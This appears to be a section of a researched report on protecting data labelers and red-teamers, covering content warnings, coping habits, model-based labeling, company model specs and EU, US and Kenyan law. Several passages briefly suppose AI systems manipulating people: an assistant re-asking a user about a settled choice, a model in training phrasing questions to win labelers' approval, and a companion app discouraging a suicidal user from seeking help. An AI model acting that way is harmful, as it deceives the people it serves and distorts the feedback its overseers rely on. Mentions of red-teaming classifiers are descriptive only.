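A warning could help people prepare for upsetting material or let them avoid it. The evidence on whether warnings help people prepare is discouraging. PsyPost's *Instagram's content warning screens may increase anxiety, study finds* describes three studies at Flinders University that tested the screens Instagram places over sensitive images. Those studies concern people browsing an app, not labelers. A labeler who learns what a job contains before accepting it can choose another one, which is a good reason to warn people even if the warning makes them anxious.

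Whether labelers are warned about harmful content often depends on the individual who designs the task. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, 16 in companies and seven in universities. The tasks included labeling hate speech and writing prompts to provoke harmful answers. The designers had no common standard for when to warn workers. One assumed that regular internet use had already hardened most of them. Another worked out with colleagues how much harmful content each task should contain. Some wrote explicit warnings, while one used search keywords such as "toxicity" to hint at the content.

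Designers who didn't warn people about harmful content mostly worried that a warning would distort their data. If a designer warns people that a form contains biased job advertisements, they may look for bias they would otherwise have missed, and those who decline may be the ones whose reactions the designer needs. Other designers thought that giving no warning damages the data more. One had noticed shorter and vaguer answers after failing to warn people properly. Qian and colleagues report these opinions but didn't test which is right.

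Warning workers about disturbing content conflicts less with getting unbiased labels than the designers feared. A person deciding whether to take a job needs to know that it contains descriptions of rape, but not which description the researcher expects people to find worse. Designers could test the effect of a more detailed warning by giving it to a random half of workers and a general warning to the other half, then comparing their labels, how many quit and how they felt afterwards. Both groups would still know enough to refuse the job.

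Stopping partway can cost crowdworkers money too. One designer told workers that quitting would not count against them, but they would lose their pay for the task. If one person in 20 leaves halfway through, paying them for the work they have done adds less than 3 percent to the wage bill. Designers should also record who skips what, because if the people most hurt by a text leave, the remaining labels will come from people who mind it less.

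Complaints may never reach the designer. One platform showed its feedback form only to people who finished, so those who left because the material upset them couldn't say so. One designer got around a similar problem by making a form pop up when someone tried to leave. Another had stopped collecting feedback altogether, believing that workers exaggerate. Company rules didn't always help. One designer's employer had guidelines on informing workers, but the designer expected no consequences for ignoring them.

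### Advice borrowed from other professions

Red-teamers have an additional problem because they help produce the cruelty they record. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text. A red-teamer who knows that a chatbot has no feelings may still react to abusing it.

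The paper therefore looks for protective habits in four jobs that share something with red-teaming. Actors play malicious people, therapists must come to terms with their part in possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible events, and moderators review one item after another. Many actors deliberately step out of a role after a performance, and therapists regularly discuss difficult cases with a supervisor. A company could copy both habits by scheduling time after a session for red-teamers to drop the character and talk to a colleague. No trial has shown that these proposals protect red-teamers.

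Advice that experienced professionals trust can fail when tested. Some guides for journalists suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No evidence of protection* with 202 people doing a simulated moderation job. The technique didn't reduce anxiety, negative feelings or unwanted memories of the images, and they advise against recommending it to moderators. Stepping out of a role or talking to a supervisor may work better, but companies that adopt these habits should measure the results.

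### Letting a model judge instead

The surest way to protect people from a harmful text is to have a model read it instead. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced an influential version of this. A model wrote two answers to a harmful request, and a model then chose the one that better satisfied a principle from a short written list. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmfulness in training the reward model. The researchers collected about 183,000 comparisons this way, while people still judged helpfulness.

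Red-teamers had still worked with harmful material, since they wrote roughly 42,500 of the requests. The model was also overconfident when it reasoned before choosing. Its confidence was nearly always close to 100 percent, so the researchers capped the recorded value at 60 percent.

Anthropic later trained a set of filters on examples written by models, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). To test the filters, it had 183 people spend an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past them. People's work thus changed from reading harmful examples to attacking a model, which has its own risks.

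People still have to check the model's judgements. Park and colleagues cite a test in which software that detects abusive comments appeared to rank a toxic comment above a harmless one 95 percent of the time. The figure fell to 73 percent when researchers allowed for individual labelers contradicting themselves. Current models may do better, but a developer can't confirm that without asking people.

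Checking a model's labels takes far fewer readers than doing all the labeling by hand. Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts a day and gets 5 percent wrong. People who check a random 200 can estimate its error rate to within about three percentage points, and the other 9,800 texts need no human reader. But if the model makes a dangerous mistake only once in 2,000 texts, the sample has a 90 percent chance of containing none. To find such mistakes, checkers have to look where the mistakes are likely, which means reading more of the worst material.

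Automation can therefore make the remaining jobs harder. Qian and colleagues note that as software takes over routine labeling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive cases. Park and colleagues report that on X in 2024, automated systems handled only 0.25 percent of the hate-speech posts the company removed, and moderators handled the rest. That is one company's practice two years ago, but it shows how much work can be left for people after years of automation. A developer that replaces nine out of ten labelers should lower the tenth person's daily limit, because that person will see fewer harmless items each day.

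### What companies tell their models

AI companies have written rules for the questions their models ask users. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency". It also rules out creating false impressions through selective framing, which would cover a leading question that contains no false statement. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question without stopping work, but be especially willing to pause just before a destructive action. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, because it reserves interruptions for when an answer matters most.

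OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis. It also tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a clarifying question. They should usually state their assumptions and go ahead, but ask when a mistake would be too serious. They should not ask about trivial details or "just for the sake of being engaging", which would rule out teasing a user with a secret.

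These documents guide training, but users can't rely on every model to follow them. They govern how a model behaves in conversation but don't cover how the company words its forms for labelers, how much violent material it assigns in a day, or whether it pays labelers who stop. OpenAI could enforce all of its Model Spec and still send a contractor thousands of descriptions of abuse.

### What European law forbids

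The European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms, except those run by small companies, from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or seriously impairs their ability to decide freely. The European Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, including repeatedly asking someone to "make a choice where that choice has already been made". The assistant that asked Alice every evening whether she still wanted to keep to her diet was doing this. But the law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' material and spreads it to the public, which includes social networks but usually not assistants that only answer people privately.

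The EU's AI Act covers such assistants because it binds companies that provide or use AI systems. It bans subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A companion app that talked a suicidal user out of seeking help might meet that test, but a programming assistant that nudged someone towards a quick patch almost certainly wouldn't.

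A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The simulated users whom Williams and colleagues described as gullible would not be covered for that reason alone.

The AI Act also mostly exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Labelers do much of their work at that stage, so a model in training that worded its questions to win their approval would probably fall outside the ban, even though its developers might later release a product shaped by the answers.

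### Labour law, and the harm it misses

Labor law covers burden and distress better than the AI rules do, but only for some workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that use automated systems to organize paid work through an app or website. These companies must assess risks to workers' mental health, and may not use automated monitoring or decision-making in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. An algorithm that set impossible labeling quotas could break that rule. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. The directive covers only work done in the EU, and these health protections apply only to people with an employment relationship, so they do not cover a labeler in Nairobi or a self-employed one in Paris.

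In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect employees from recognised hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". Those words don't mention psychological injury, and many American labelers and red-teamers work as independent contractors rather than employees. Kenya's broader law makes whoever runs a workplace responsible for the safety, health and welfare of everyone working there. Sama ran the workplace where labelers read violent texts for OpenAI, so this rule placed the duty on Sama and not on OpenAI.

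None of these rules covers accidental steering of labelers. Health and safety law protects the person answering, who may not be harmed by a leading question. The bans on manipulation protect users from bad decisions about their own lives. The closest rule is the AI Act's article on training data, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to manage how people label their data and to look for certain biases. It doesn't require them to test whether a different wording changes the answers. A developer could use a slanted question template, collect consistent answers and still comply with every rule described here.
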